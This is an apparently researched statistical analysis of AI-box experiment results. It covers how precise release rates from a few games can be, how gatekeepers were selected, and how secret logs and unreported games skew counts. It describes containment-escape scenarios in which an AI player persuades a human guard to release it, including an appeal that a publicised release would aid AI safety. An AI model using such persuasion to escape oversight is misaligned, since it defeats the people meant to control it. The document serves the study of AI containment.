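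## How precise a rate can so few games give?

Suppose the reported games were a fair sample, with typical players and no missing results. This assumption is generous, but it isolates the uncertainty due to the small number of games. Yudkowsky got out of the box in three of five games, so the obvious estimate of the failure rate against him is 60%, but the true rate could be far from that.

The usual model treats each game as a toss of a weighted coin, which lands on "release" with the same probability p every time, whatever happened in earlier games. The number of releases X in n games then follows a binomial distribution:

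P(X = x) = C(n, x) p^x (1 − p)^(n − x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of orders in which x releases can fall among n games. For three releases in five games it is 10, so the probability is 10p³(1 − p)². That is 35% if the true rate is 60%, 31% if it is 50%, 20% if it is 80%, and 13% if it is 30%. Three releases in five games would be unremarkable under any of these rates.

### Intervals for a handful of games

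Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range built by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The "exact" method, or Clopper–Pearson interval, works directly from the binomial formula. For Yudkowsky's record of three releases in five games, the lower end is about 15%, the rate at which three or more releases would have only a 2.5% chance. The upper end is about 95%, the rate at which three or fewer would have only a 2.5% chance.

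The Wilson interval uses an approximation and is usually narrower. If p̂ = x/n is the observed share and z = 1.96, its ends are

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

The first term pulls the centre of the interval towards 50%, most strongly when n is small. The table compares both methods with the Wald interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which most introductory textbooks teach.

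| Record | Observed share | Textbook interval | Exact interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's first two games, 2 in 2 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 16% to 100% | 34% to 100% |
| All of Yudkowsky's games, 3 in 5 | 60% | 17% to 103% | 15% to 95% | 23% to 88% |
| Tuxedage, if 2 in 5 | 40% | −3% to 83% | 5% to 85% | 12% to 77% |
| Tuxedage, if 3 in 6 | 50% | 10% to 90% | 12% to 88% | 19% to 81% |

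The textbook confidence interval is unreliable for so few games. For Yudkowsky's five games, it includes rates above 100%. For his first two, which both ended in release, it puts the rate at exactly 100% with no margin of error. The formula assumes that the observed share varies around the true rate in a bell-shaped curve, but five games can produce only six different shares. It also estimates the spread from the observed share, so the estimated spread is zero whenever every game ends the same way.

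Besides sometimes giving silly endpoints, textbook 95% intervals can contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time. If the true rate were 80% and many people each played five games, only 67% of their intervals would contain 80%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the problem persists in much larger samples and varies erratically with sample size. When the true rate is 50%, a nominal 95% interval has 95.1% coverage with 17 observations but only 91.9% with 40. They checked 11 popular textbooks for advice on when the formula is safe and found the usual conditions defective. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which is derived from a Bayesian method. They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" because it often covers the true rate much more than 95% of the time.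 It is still useful if the aim is to avoid claiming too much.

Even with the better methods, five games cannot distinguish a gatekeeper who gives way 25% of the time from one who gives way 80% of the time. But they do count against very low rates. If the true rate in Yudkowsky's games had been only 3%, three or more releases would be expected in only about one in 4,000 sets of five games.

After losing to Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper, Tuxedage wondered whether he was a skilled player who had met bad circumstances or had been lucky in his one win, and he left readers to decide. Readers could not have told from the results, because by then he had secured one release in four games as the AI, which gives an exact interval of 1% to 81% for his release rate.

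### What a Bayesian would conclude

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for the failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with the results. A Beta(a, b) prior, whose mean is a/(a + b), is convenient because after x releases in n games it becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain that this prior can be read as imaginary earlier data, namely a events in a + b trials.

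A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Updating it with Yudkowsky's three releases and two holds gives Beta(4, 3), which has a mean of 4/7, or 57%, and a central 95% interval from 22% to 88%. A Bayesian can say that the rate has a 95% probability of being in that interval, given the prior and the model. A frequentist would say only that the method used to construct the interval captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples.

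The uniform prior is harmless if nobody has a strong opinion, but people who argue about AI boxes do. Two sceptics might both expect a failure rate of 1%. One is very sure and uses Beta(1, 99), which is like having seen one release in 100 games. After Yudkowsky's five games, this sceptic's mean estimate is 4/105, or just under 4%. The other is less sure and uses Beta(0.1, 9.9), which is equivalent to only ten earlier games. That sceptic's mean rises to 3.1/15, or about 21%. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, but with so little data, the answer depends heavily on how firmly each held the initial opinion.

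### Gatekeepers who have never lost

Some gatekeepers have won every game. MixedNuts, for example, kept the AI in the box twice. Such gatekeepers have an observed failure rate of zero, so it is useful to ask how high their true rate could be without making such a record surprising.

If the rate is p, the chance of no releases in n independent games is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

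p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound on the release rate is 78% for MixedNuts's two games and still 63% for three games without a release. These bounds are one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. A two-sided exact interval for three games without a release would reach 71%.

When n is large, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when a report claims that an operation has no serious complications. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

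Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut only for more than 30 cases. With three games it gives 100%, which is useless. Browne suggests dividing 3 by n + 1.7 instead (*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*), which gives 64% for three games, close to the correct 63%.

Showing that a gatekeeper's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 games without a release. At two hours each, that is nearly 600 hours of conversation, and after a single release 299 games would no longer be enough. Nobody has reported a record close to this long. A short unbeaten run is weak evidence that a gatekeeper will keep winning. SoundLogic, for example, had won all his earlier games as gatekeeper before he let Tuxedage out.

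The upper bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. With a uniform prior, three holds give Beta(1, 4), whose mean of 20% is the Bayesian probability of a release in the next game. The 63% upper bound would be much too high an estimate of that probability. Winkler and colleagues give a medical example of the same mistake. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, which was too low. Using the mean of a distribution based on all the available information gave 5.3%.

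Winkler and colleagues also show that the choice of prior strongly affects the estimate when no event has occurred. After ten trials without an event, priors that statisticians commonly call uninformative can put the 95% upper limit on the event rate anywhere from nearly zero to 24%. A Bayesian estimate for a gatekeeper who has never lost therefore needs a well-justified prior.

Even 299 holds would establish a bound only if the model's assumptions were correct. In a 2015 mailing-list discussion of reliability testing, Peter Bishop gave a formula that accounts for the chance that they are wrong. In the worst case, the expected failure rate is the probability that the assumptions are wrong, plus the probability that they are right times the statistical bound. If there were a 10% chance that the test games differed in some important way from the real situation, a 1% bound would become 0.10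 + 0.90 × 0.01, or about 11%, and playing more games would hardly lower it.

### Adding the games together

Combining Yudkowsky's and Tuxedage's records narrows the interval from about 80 percentage points to about 60, which is still wide enough to be consistent with almost any opinion about the failure rate. Together they have six releases in 11 games, or 55%, with an exact interval from 23% to 83%. If Tuxedage's record was really two in five, the total is five in ten and the interval runs from 19% to 81%.

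If the unconfirmed figure of 24 releases in 26 games for Corwin is right, adding his series gives the three players together 30 releases in 37 games, or 81%. (With two in five for Tuxedage, it is 29 in 36, also 81%.) The exact interval for 30 in 37 is fairly narrow, at 65% to 92%, but Corwin played 70% of the games, so the pooled rate mostly reflects his results. *AI Boxing Containment* establishes only that he had between 1 and 25 releases, so the pooled rate could in principle be anywhere from 19% to 84%.

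The figure is much lower without Corwin's games. Of the 20 other games listed individually, nine (45%) ended in release. Brown and colleagues tabulate Jeffreys limits of 25% and 66% for nine in 20. Adding Corwin's games, 24 of which supposedly ended in release, raises the share to 72%. A writer could therefore report either "about half" or "nearly three quarters" by choosing whether to include him.

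There is also some evidence that the three main players had different rates. Five of the seven holds in their 37 games fell in the 11 games that Yudkowsky and Tuxedage played. If all three players had the same rate, a split at least that lopsided in the same direction would occur by chance only about 1.6% of the time. This again depends on the unconfirmed 24. If that figure is right, the pooled 81% averages quite different rates, weighted by how many games each person played. A simple average of the three players' own shares is 67%.

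### Why 26 games may be worth two

The interval of 65% to 92% also relies on the games being independent. They are not independent if the aim is to learn about AI players in general, because Corwin played the AI in 26 of them, a problem statisticians call clustering. If Corwin was unusually persuasive, all 26 results reflect it.

The standard correction uses the correlation ρ between the results of two games by the same player. With m games per player, the variance of the average result is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the games were independent. The effective number of games is therefore

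n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

One player's 26 games count as 26 when ρ is 0, because the AI player's identity makes no difference, and as only one when ρ is 1, because each player either always wins or always loses. A ρ of about 0.5 would arise if half of all AI players won 85% of their games and the other half won 15%. Corwin's 26 games would then count as 26/(1 + 25 × 0.5), or 1.9, so his whole series would give about as much information about AI players in general as two games by two different people.

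More games from the same players would hardly help. With ρ at 0.5, one player's games always count as fewer than two independent games, however many they play. Yudkowsky's five games count as about 1.7 independent games, and so do Tuxedage's six. All 37 games together count as about five if the three players get nearly equal weight, but only three and a half if the results are simply added up, because Corwin's games then dominate the total.

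Nobody knows the real value of ρ, and three players are far too few to estimate it. A milder correlation of 0.1 would make Corwin's games count as seven independent games instead of two. The correction for clustering matters when people use his games to predict how often another AI player would get out, but all 26 games count toward estimating how often Corwin himself would get out against the sort of people he approached, provided his own rate stayed the same.

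### Stopping after two losses

Yudkowsky writes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he stopped after losing two games in a row, because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. He had not planned to play exactly five games. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether the reason for stopping affects what the results mean.

If many AI players with a true release rate of 50% each stopped after losing two games in a row, the average of their individual win rates would be about 37%. A quarter of them would lose their first two games and finish with a record of 0%. The rest would win at least one game, but their series would also end with two losses.

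The bias comes from averaging the players' percentages, which gives a two-game failure as much weight as a 20-game success. The average player under this rule plays six games and wins three of them, so dividing total releases by total games would give 50% in the long run. The stopping rule affects when each player leaves but doesn't change the chance of winning the next game.

The stopping rule doesn't affect a Bayesian analysis of Yudkowsky's record. The probability of three releases followed by two holds is p³(1 − p)², whether he planned to play five games or to stop after two straight losses. If he had planned five games, the three releases could have come in any of ten orders, so the probability of getting three in total is ten times as large. But that factor is the same for every value of p, so it cancels out. The likelihood still peaks at 60%, and a uniform prior still gives a Beta(4,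 3) posterior.

The argument holds only if the decision to stop depended solely on the results so far. If Yudkowsky had quit because he noticed that his approach no longer worked, his decision would be evidence about his chances in a sixth game, beyond the two losses. The assumption of one constant rate would also be wrong.

Frequentists do care about the rule, because the coverage of an interval depends on what would have happened in all the samples that might have occurred. An interval designed for exactly five games has no guaranteed coverage for someone who might have stopped after two or carried on to 20. They can build a new one, however. From a fresh start, a player following the two-loss rule either loses twice, with probability (1 − p)², or gets another release first. The chance of at least k releases before stopping is therefore

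P(K ≥ k) = [1 − (1 − p)²]^k

Using this formula in the same way as the exact method gives an interval of 16% to 92% for Yudkowsky's three releases, compared with 15% to 95% for a fixed five games. The two schools get nearly the same answer here, although they disagree about the principle. The lack of an announced stopping rule is a harder problem for frequentists. Yudkowsky stopped because of how losing made him feel, and we can't know what he would have done after different results.

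Tuxedage nearly stopped at the same point. After two straight losses in September 2013, he wrote that he didn't plan to play again, and set a price he hoped nobody would pay: $3,000 per game, plus another $3,000 if he won. He had then been released in 25% of his games. Two more wins apparently raised that to 50% by the end of the year.

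## Who agreed to play, and how does that shift the rate?

The gatekeepers volunteered, paid for a game or agreed when an AI player asked them, and the AI players chose among them by their own criteria. Because the gatekeepers were not a random sample, a failure rate computed from these games describes only people who agree to play AI-box games. Other people may let the AI out more or less often.

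### How each series found its gatekeepers

Yudkowsky had the narrowest criterion. He stated on the protocol page that he would play only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine even a transhuman AI persuading them. This suits a game meant to refute that claim. The messages about both 2002 games are in the SL4 archive, so Russell and McFadzean probably came from that list's small readership. *AI in a box* (Arepo, 2011) reports that both thought beforehand they were unlikely to let the AI out, and that McFadzean thought it impossible.

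Yudkowsky played his first two games against convinced advocates of boxing, but he relaxed that policy for the three later games. *AI-box experiment* quotes him as saying that the people offering him thousands of dollars did not seem sincerely convinced that a transhuman AI would fail to persuade them, and that "they were just curious". The money tempted him, and he played after checking that they could afford to lose it. His record of three releases in five games therefore combines two different groups. Both advocates of boxing released the AI, as did one of the three curious players.

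Tuxedage sold places to the highest bidders. He first asked for $150 per game plus $150 for a win, then raised this to $300 plus $450 for a win after receiving many offers. The $750 he later reported as the stake on a release therefore probably includes the $300 fee. He also refused to play friends, partly to avoid losing them and partly because he thought they were easier to beat. He made an exception for Alexei, whom he knew slightly. Alexei had said in the comments that it was "not that hard to say no" and had asked for an opponent who had played the AI at least once.

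Corwin approached his gatekeepers, but it is unclear where he found them. The commenter who tried to recall the series thought they were probably all from outside the LessWrong community. LessWrong only started in 2009, so the commenter presumably meant people outside the circle that argued about AI. If that is right, Corwin's gatekeepers were closer to ordinary people than anyone else's, so it is especially unfortunate that details of his series are missing.

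Ra recruited a housemate. The gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* dismissed the proposal at first, because losing to someone of roughly equal ability seemed impossible. This gatekeeper already believed that a real superintelligence would get out, and so would not have met Yudkowsky's criterion.

Two gatekeepers beat Tuxedage in September 2013. He asked them how likely an "Oracle" AI, one that only answers questions, was to beat them. Alexei said 99% and the anonymous gatekeeper said 50%. Tuxedage noted afterwards that, unlike Yudkowsky, he had played people who believed they could lose to a real AI.

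### The forecasts before Tuxedage's two lost games

Alexei had forecast a 2% chance of a release and the anonymous gatekeeper less than 1%, while Tuxedage had forecast 90% and 85% for the same games. Tuxedage would have had a 1.5% chance of losing both games if his forecasts were right, and at least a 97% chance if the gatekeepers' were. He lost both, which favours the gatekeepers' forecasts over his by about 65 to one.

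Both gatekeepers afterwards thought they had been overconfident. Alexei said he had come close to losing a couple of times. The anonymous gatekeeper, who had wanted to prove that winning was trivial, said the game had "completely and utterly refuted" that premise. They formed these impressions after an exhausting evening that had cost each of them $300, and Tuxedage wondered whether his gatekeepers' praise was "post-purchase rationalization". Still, a gatekeeper who is nearly persuaded learns something that the result doesn't record.

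Such extreme forecasts partly reflect how the games were arranged. A gatekeeper pays $300 to play and another $450 if he releases the AI, so one who expects to lose 2% of the time expects to pay $309, while one who expects to lose half the time expects to pay $525. This pricing makes confident gatekeepers more likely to play, and Tuxedage had a reason to accept only if he thought his own chances were good. People with moderate opinions had less reason to play on either side.

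Alexei explained that his 2% came from being unable to imagine an argument that would persuade him, which led him to conclude that he could not lose. He later called this "a terrible method of estimating how likely I am to be persuaded". Yudkowsky's policy required gatekeepers to reason the same way, so it may have selected people who underestimated their own risk. A commenter on Tuxedage's earlier post suggested that not understanding how gatekeepers lose "may be a very good predictor for losing". Alexei is a counterexample, although he spent the week and a half before the game studying the rules and working out how an AI player might win.

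### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that 10% of people are curious types who release the AI in 60% of games, and that the other 90% are determined types who release it in 5%. These numbers are invented. The failure rate in the whole population is

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5%

Now suppose that curious people are much keener to play, so that they make up 70% of volunteers. The failure rate in the games is

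0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 43.5%

Everyone has behaved honestly and every result is public, but the games show about four times the population rate. The error is the product of two differences. If v is the share of curious people among volunteers and w is their share of the population, then

error = (v − w) × (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.60 × 0.55 = 33 percentage points

Selection shifts the rate only if the two types differ both in how often they volunteer and in how often they release the AI.

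For curious people to make up 10% of the population but 70% of volunteers, they must be 21 times as likely to volunteer as determined people, for example 21 in 1,000 against one in 1,000. That is not far-fetched for a two-hour game about a hypothetical AI, which most people would never think of playing.

Playing more games with the same sort of volunteers doesn't help. After 1,000 games, the 95% interval would narrow to about 40% to 47%, far above 10.5%.

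### Reweighting the games

Survey researchers often correct this kind of error by reweighting, which means counting some people more heavily than others so that the sample has the same mix of types as the population. The weight for a type is its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the example, each game with a curious gatekeeper gets a weight of 0.10/0.70, or one seventh, and each game with a determined one gets 0.90/0.30, or three.

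Suppose that in 200 games, 140 curious gatekeepers release the AI 84 times and 60 determined ones release it three times. The raw release rate is 87 out of 200, or 43.5%. After weighting, the 84 releases count as 12 and the three count as nine, so the population rate is 21 out of a weighted total of 200, or 10.5%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. Three games now account for nine of the 21 weighted releases, so one more or one fewer release by a determined gatekeeper would move the estimate by 1.5 percentage points. The effective number of games is commonly approximated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 74, which means the weighting loses nearly two thirds of the information. With 20 games in the same proportions, the effective number would be about seven.

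The AI-box records don't contain what this method needs. Every gatekeeper would need to be classified before the game, since it would be circular to call people curious because they let the AI out. We would also need to know how common each type is among the people the rate is meant to describe. And the method works only if volunteers of each type behave like non-volunteers of the same type, which nobody can check from the games alone.

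Tuxedage came closest to collecting the right data. He asked his gatekeepers why they wanted to play, how likely he was to win, and how likely it was that anyone would build a human-level AI this century. Alexei answered 80% to the last question and the anonymous gatekeeper answered 5–10%, but both kept Tuxedage in the box. For most other gatekeepers in the records, little is public beyond a name, and the names of Corwin's 26 aren't public.

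Hal Finney had proposed something similar in July 2002. He suggested that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game and offer reasons for keeping the AI in. He wanted to make a release more impressive by showing how committed the gatekeeper had been. Transcripts of the questioning would also have described the gatekeepers before anyone knew the results. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and said he would suggest it next time, but no such transcript seems to have appeared for his three later games.

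### Which way the bias runs

The two-type example assumes that volunteers are easier to persuade than other people, and there is some reason to believe this. SoundLogic wanted to play because he couldn't imagine what kind of argument would work on him and was curious how he would respond. Curiosity gives a gatekeeper a reason to pay attention, and one who pays attention is easier to persuade than one who has stopped listening. Curious gatekeepers may also stay longer. Ra's housemate could have stopped after two hours but kept going for about four, and gave in near the end.

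Volunteers' beliefs about AI may also matter. Garret described a theory that Yudkowsky only needed to convince gatekeepers that a publicised release would increase interest in AI safety, and that this would be good. That argument would not persuade someone who doesn't care about AI safety. One commenter under Tuxedage's report wondered whether LessWrong readers let the AI out because they are "too capable of taking arguments seriously", a weakness the commenter thought the general population mostly lacks. Another replied that ordinary people would be vulnerable to other arguments, such as that it is unchristian or illiberal to imprison someone who has done nothing wrong.

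Someone who has never worried about AI might also see little reason to keep it locked up. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion Byzantine Laser started on the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, a poster called Saerain admitted to being "a very poor candidate" for gatekeeper because a malicious superintelligence seemed so improbable. Another poster, remade, guessed that the hardest people to persuade would be very honest people who had promised not to release the AI, paranoid people, and people satisfied with life as it is, perhaps including some religious people. The Christian woman in the remembered version of Corwin's series would fit the last group. This is all guesswork, but it suggests that sharing Yudkowsky's concerns could make a gatekeeper either harder or easier to persuade.

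Volunteers also have advantages over an ordinary person, because they usually know the game, have often read about earlier ones and want to win. The anonymous gatekeeper had studied Tuxedage's methods by reading Tuxedage's posts. People who suspect they might lose can also stay away. One commenter under the account of Ra's game had easily won as gatekeeper against a friend, but would not offer to play strangers, who might spend weeks preparing to be as cruel as possible. "I might lose, too", the commenter added. If many vulnerable people stay away for this reason, curious types might make up only 2% of volunteers. The failure rate among games in the two-type example would then be 6.1%, below the population's 10.5%.

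Both effects can occur at once. If curious people still made up 70% of volunteers, forewarning would have to cut everyone's chance of releasing the AI by about three quarters to bring the rate in the games down to 10.5%. We don't know whether its effect is anywhere near that large, so the direction of the bias is uncertain for people in general.

The games more likely overstate the rate for trained staff, because an employer can screen out people who are playing to see what happens. Arenamontanus, another poster on the Eclipse Phase forum, compared the games with prisons, passing on a colleague's observation that many prisoners presumably argue for their release and very few get out that way. He also pointed out that a prison has checks on each decision and sanctions for disloyal jailers. Because the rules differ as well as the guards, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference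 is due to the kind of person on guard.

### Followers and outsiders

The RationalWiki article *AI-box experiment* claims that Yudkowsky won against "his own acolytes" and lost to outsiders, and suggests that this record shows how robust his ideas seem to people who don't already believe them. It later describes his gatekeepers as "random people who challenge Yudkowsky". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the article doesn't explain how followers were distinguished from outsiders.

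The label fits the first two gatekeepers poorly. Russell and McFadzean both posted on SL4, so they moved in Yudkowsky's circle, but under his policy they played because they disagreed with him about boxing. Shulman, the gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's third win, has since written that he still supports some kinds of boxing. The article quotes Wallace, who kept the AI in, as saying that he treated its release as a serious question but "at no point was I on the verge of doing it". We can't tell from this description of how he played whether he was an outsider.

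Even if the labels are right, they are weak evidence. There are ten ways to pick two outsiders from five gatekeepers, and only one picks the two who held, so a perfect match would happen by chance one time in ten. The writer also knew the results before applying the labels. Both gatekeepers who held played in games with thousands of dollars at stake, while two of the three who let the AI out played in games worth $10 and $20, so money could explain the same pattern.

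The other series don't support the claim either. Tuxedage expected Alexei's "strong feelings on friendly AI" to bring an easy victory, but Alexei was a very difficult gatekeeper. According to a recollection of Corwin's series, nearly all the gatekeepers from outside the community let the AI out. That recollection is unreliable, but if it is correct, outsiders were the easiest gatekeepers.

### Who agrees to play the AI

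Far more people want to play the gatekeeper than the AI. One commenter under Tuxedage's report had offered to be a gatekeeper several times without finding an opponent, and concluded that there was "a shortage of prospective AIs and a glut of prospective Gatekeepers". Another wanted to play but could afford only about $5.

AI players were still scarce at the time of Ra's game. A commenter on the housemate's account of it offered to be the gatekeeper at ten to one, staking at least $10,000 against $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. At least one other commenter offered the same terms. At those odds, an AI player breaks even with a one-in-eleven chance of getting out. If nobody accepted, that would suggest that few people rate their chances above 9%, though it could also be that many do but don't have $1,000 to risk.

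People who agree to play the AI are therefore unusual. Ra was sure of winning, and Fjoelsvider believed that an AI could easily escape. The effect on the rate depends on whether such people are also more persuasive. Some clearly weren't trying to be persuasive, since Alexei found the other AI players he had read about "insincere and ineffectual". But some would-be gatekeepers, including Alexei, ask for an opponent who has already played or won as the AI, which probably gives experienced AI players a larger share of the games.

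AI players also choose their gatekeepers. Tuxedage's rule against playing friends probably reduced his wins, if he was right that friends are easier to beat, while Ra played someone whose weaknesses Ra already knew. Secrecy narrows the choice further. A poster on the Eclipse Phase forum suggested that someone beat Yudkowsky, admit to having lied about keeping the secret, and publish the log. He added that he would never get a game after saying this. Yudkowsky had good reason to avoid such a person, who might also have been unusually hard to persuade.

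## What do secret logs and unreported games hide?

Players never reported some AI-box games, so those results are missing from any count. For most of the games they did report, they published the result but not the log, so a reader can count a release without knowing how it came about. Either omission can distort the failure rate on its own.

### Announcing a game before it starts

In his protocol, Yudkowsky suggests that the players post their agreement and the handicap in a public forum before the game. Outsiders then know to expect a result and can ask for it if nobody posts one. Without an announcement, the players can wait until they know who won before deciding whether to mention the game.

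Few players are known to have followed the suggestion. The gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* "didn't preregister the game", but had agreed with Ra to post about it afterwards. If they agreed before they knew the result, they would presumably have posted even if the gatekeeper had kept the AI in the box, but outsiders have only the gatekeeper's word about the agreement.

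Alexei came closer by challenging Tuxedage publicly, in the comments under Tuxedage's post, and naming the sums he would pay if he lost. Anyone who had read that thread could later have asked what happened. Tuxedage said regulars of the LessWrong chat channel could testify that he and SoundLogic had set up their game fairly. It is unclear whether Yudkowsky had announced either of his 2002 games beforehand.

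Yudkowsky's two losses show how much a late report can matter. He disclosed them in *Shut up and do the impossible!*. One reader, who offered him odds of 20 to 1 in the comments, had known only about his successes until then.

### How many games are missing?

Tuxedage told Alexei in 2013 that, as far as he knew, only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI, out of "many many" games, and that an AI win was "definitely the exception rather than the norm". No list records most of those games. Alexei replied that he had thought there were more wins and was now "somewhat less outraged". In his account of the game that followed, on Tuxedage's next post, he admitted that his original challenge had been rash for this reason. He had heard about the releases but apparently not about most of the holds.

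Tuxedage's remark isn't a count, though, and he made it before readers pointed him to the release he had missed and to Corwin's series. He thought releases were rare partly because he hadn't found them.

Holds probably go unreported more often than releases, because a gatekeeper who expected to win and did has little to write about. One commenter on the account of Ra's game wondered about "publication bias" after realising that they had never reported their own "predictably" won game. They and another commenter, who had easily won against a friend, mentioned their games only because somebody else had posted about a release.

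Releases can also go unreported, perhaps because the gatekeeper is embarrassed. The AI player in the release that Tuxedage had missed never wrote about it at length. The commenter who told Tuxedage about that game first guessed there was a 70% chance that at least one more AI win had gone unrecorded, then lowered the estimate to about 50%.

### How selective reporting changes the rate

Let p be the true release rate, a the chance that the players report a release, and b the chance that they report a hold. Of all the games played, a share pa ends in a reported release and a share (1 − p)b ends in a reported hold. The share of releases among the reported games is therefore

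reported share = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Suppose people play 100 games, and the gatekeeper releases the AI in 10 and holds out in 90. If players report 90% of the releases and 10% of the holds, the public hears about nine of each and not about the other 82 games. The release rate then looks like 50% when it is actually 10%.

The odds of a release among the reported games are the true odds multiplied by a/b, so a and b affect the reported share only through their ratio. In the example, the true odds are 1 to 9 and a/b is 9, so the reported odds are even. If players report releases and holds at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and the reported share is right on average, however many games are missing.

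The calculation also works in reverse. Dividing the reported releases by a and the reported holds by b estimates how many of each there really were. The table does this, using invented reporting chances, for the 20 individually listed games outside Corwin's series, nine of which ended in release.

| Chance of reporting a release | Chance of reporting a hold | Implied releases | Implied holds | Implied release rate |
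|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| 90% | 50% | 10 | 22 | 31% |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 110 | 8% |
| 50% | 90% | 18 | 12 | 60% |

The 8% figure is right only if people have played about 100 games that the list leaves out. That is possible, since a game needs only two people and a free evening, but the only evidence for so many is Tuxedage's "many many". Nobody has measured a or b, and measuring them would require knowing about the unreported games.

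The formula also assumes that players decide game by game whether to report. This fits people who played once better than it fits the three main AI players. Tuxedage posted his losses as well as his wins, and Yudkowsky eventually disclosed all five of his results. Corwin described 26 games together, so unless he left some out, selective reporting should not have changed the ratio of wins to losses in his series. It could still have affected whether the series appeared at all, since someone who lost all 26 games as the AI might never have written the post. For a series reported together, a and b are the chances of reporting a successful series and an unsuccessful one, and a single decision can add or remove 26 results.

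### Worst-case bounds

It is possible to put limits on the rate without guessing why games are missing. Suppose there are k releases in n reported games and another m games that nobody reported. If all the missing games were holds, the release rate among all the games played is k/(n + m). If they were all releases, it is (k + m)/(n + m). The true share must lie between the two:

k/(n + m) ≤ share of releases ≤ (k + m)/(n + m)

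If players report 20 games with nine releases and leave out five games, the release rate across all games could be anywhere from 36% to 56%. With 20 missing games the range is 22.5% to 72.5%, and with 100 it is 7.5% to 91%. For n reported and m missing games, the width of the range is m/(n + m), the fraction of all games that is missing, so it doesn't depend on the reported results. The range is narrower than ten percentage points only if players left out no more than two games for every 20 they reported.

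These limits apply to the games that people actually played and don't account for chance, so the uncertainty from small samples is additional. Calculating them also requires a value for m, which nobody has.

Learning the result of a missing game narrows the range, because the game moves from m to n. Two gatekeepers mentioned their wins under the account of Ra's game. If their games aren't already in the list, adding them changes the share of games the gatekeeper lost from nine in 20 to nine in 22, or 41%. Adding the five public logs of holds that Tuxedage remembered, again assuming no overlap, gives nine in 27, or 33%. Together, these seven unlisted holds would lower the share by 12 percentage points.

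### The reasons for secrecy

Yudkowsky gives two reasons for letting the players reveal only the outcome. First, the players don't have to worry about real-world embarrassment from the AI player's trickery or the gatekeeper's stubbornness. Second, onlookers who don't know what happened to the gatekeeper "can't argue themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them".

Fear of embarrassment affects the failure rate. One player in Ra's game defended the secrecy rule, writing that they had said many things they wouldn't want posted on LessWrong and that the conversation would probably have gone differently without privacy. Another commenter on the gatekeeper's account argued that publication would give gatekeepers a "HUGE incentive" to refuse, because nobody wants to be known as the person who let the AI out. If so, games with public logs have a lower failure rate than games with secret logs.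 A real guard's employer would presumably record the conversations, so the rate with public logs may be closer to the one that matters for safety.

Yudkowsky's other reason helps his argument more than it helps anyone estimate a failure rate. Someone making that estimate sometimes has good grounds to dismiss a release, such as when the gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would not persuade a real guard.

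Some readers thought secrecy was also bad for the argument. A commenter under Tuxedage's post, who complained of "obscurantism", said that people too proud to admit that a given argument would work on them could still admit that it would work on another gatekeeper. Publishing a wide variety of successful arguments would therefore make boxes look less safe, the commenter said, and might prepare future gatekeepers to resist such arguments. Another reader doubted that a few logs would make anyone resistant. A third suspected that Tuxedage was embarrassed by how weak his arguments looked in retrospect, and suspected the same of everyone else who kept a log secret.

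A commenter offered an extra $100 for a win with the full dialogue, and Tuxedage replied that another game would probably cost less than a log. SoundLogic said he would consider showing their log to one person for $1,000, if that person agreed to secrecy and Tuxedage didn't object.

### What a reported release can mean

A gatekeeper may release the AI because they took the scenario seriously and came to believe that letting it out was right. Without the log, outsiders cannot distinguish this from several other explanations.

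The gatekeeper may have conceded to make a public point about AI risk, as in the theory Garret described. Commenters under *Shut up and do the impossible!* added that if the gatekeeper held out, AI developers might trust boxes, so the responsible choice is to report a release. One reader replied that this argument was "probably enough for me to let you out of your box". The commenter who explained it in most detail expected it to work on them too.

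They disagreed about whether this is cheating. The protocol forbids the AI player to offer "any real-world considerations", and one objector compared winning this way to faking an experiment because you already believe its conclusion. Defenders answered that the AI player offers nothing and only describes consequences that exist anyway, and that the rules let the gatekeeper drop out of character. Yudkowsky denies in the essay that he bribed anyone or broke the spirit of the experiment, and says he "just did it the hard way". His denial rules out payment, but it is less clear whether it rules out an appeal to the public good.

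A concession of this kind counts as a release under a literal reading of the protocol, because the gatekeeper made it voluntarily. It belongs in the game's release rate but not in an estimate for people guarding a real AI, who could not warn the world about dangerous AI by releasing one. The reader who found the argument convincing admitted they couldn't see how to adapt it to a real box.

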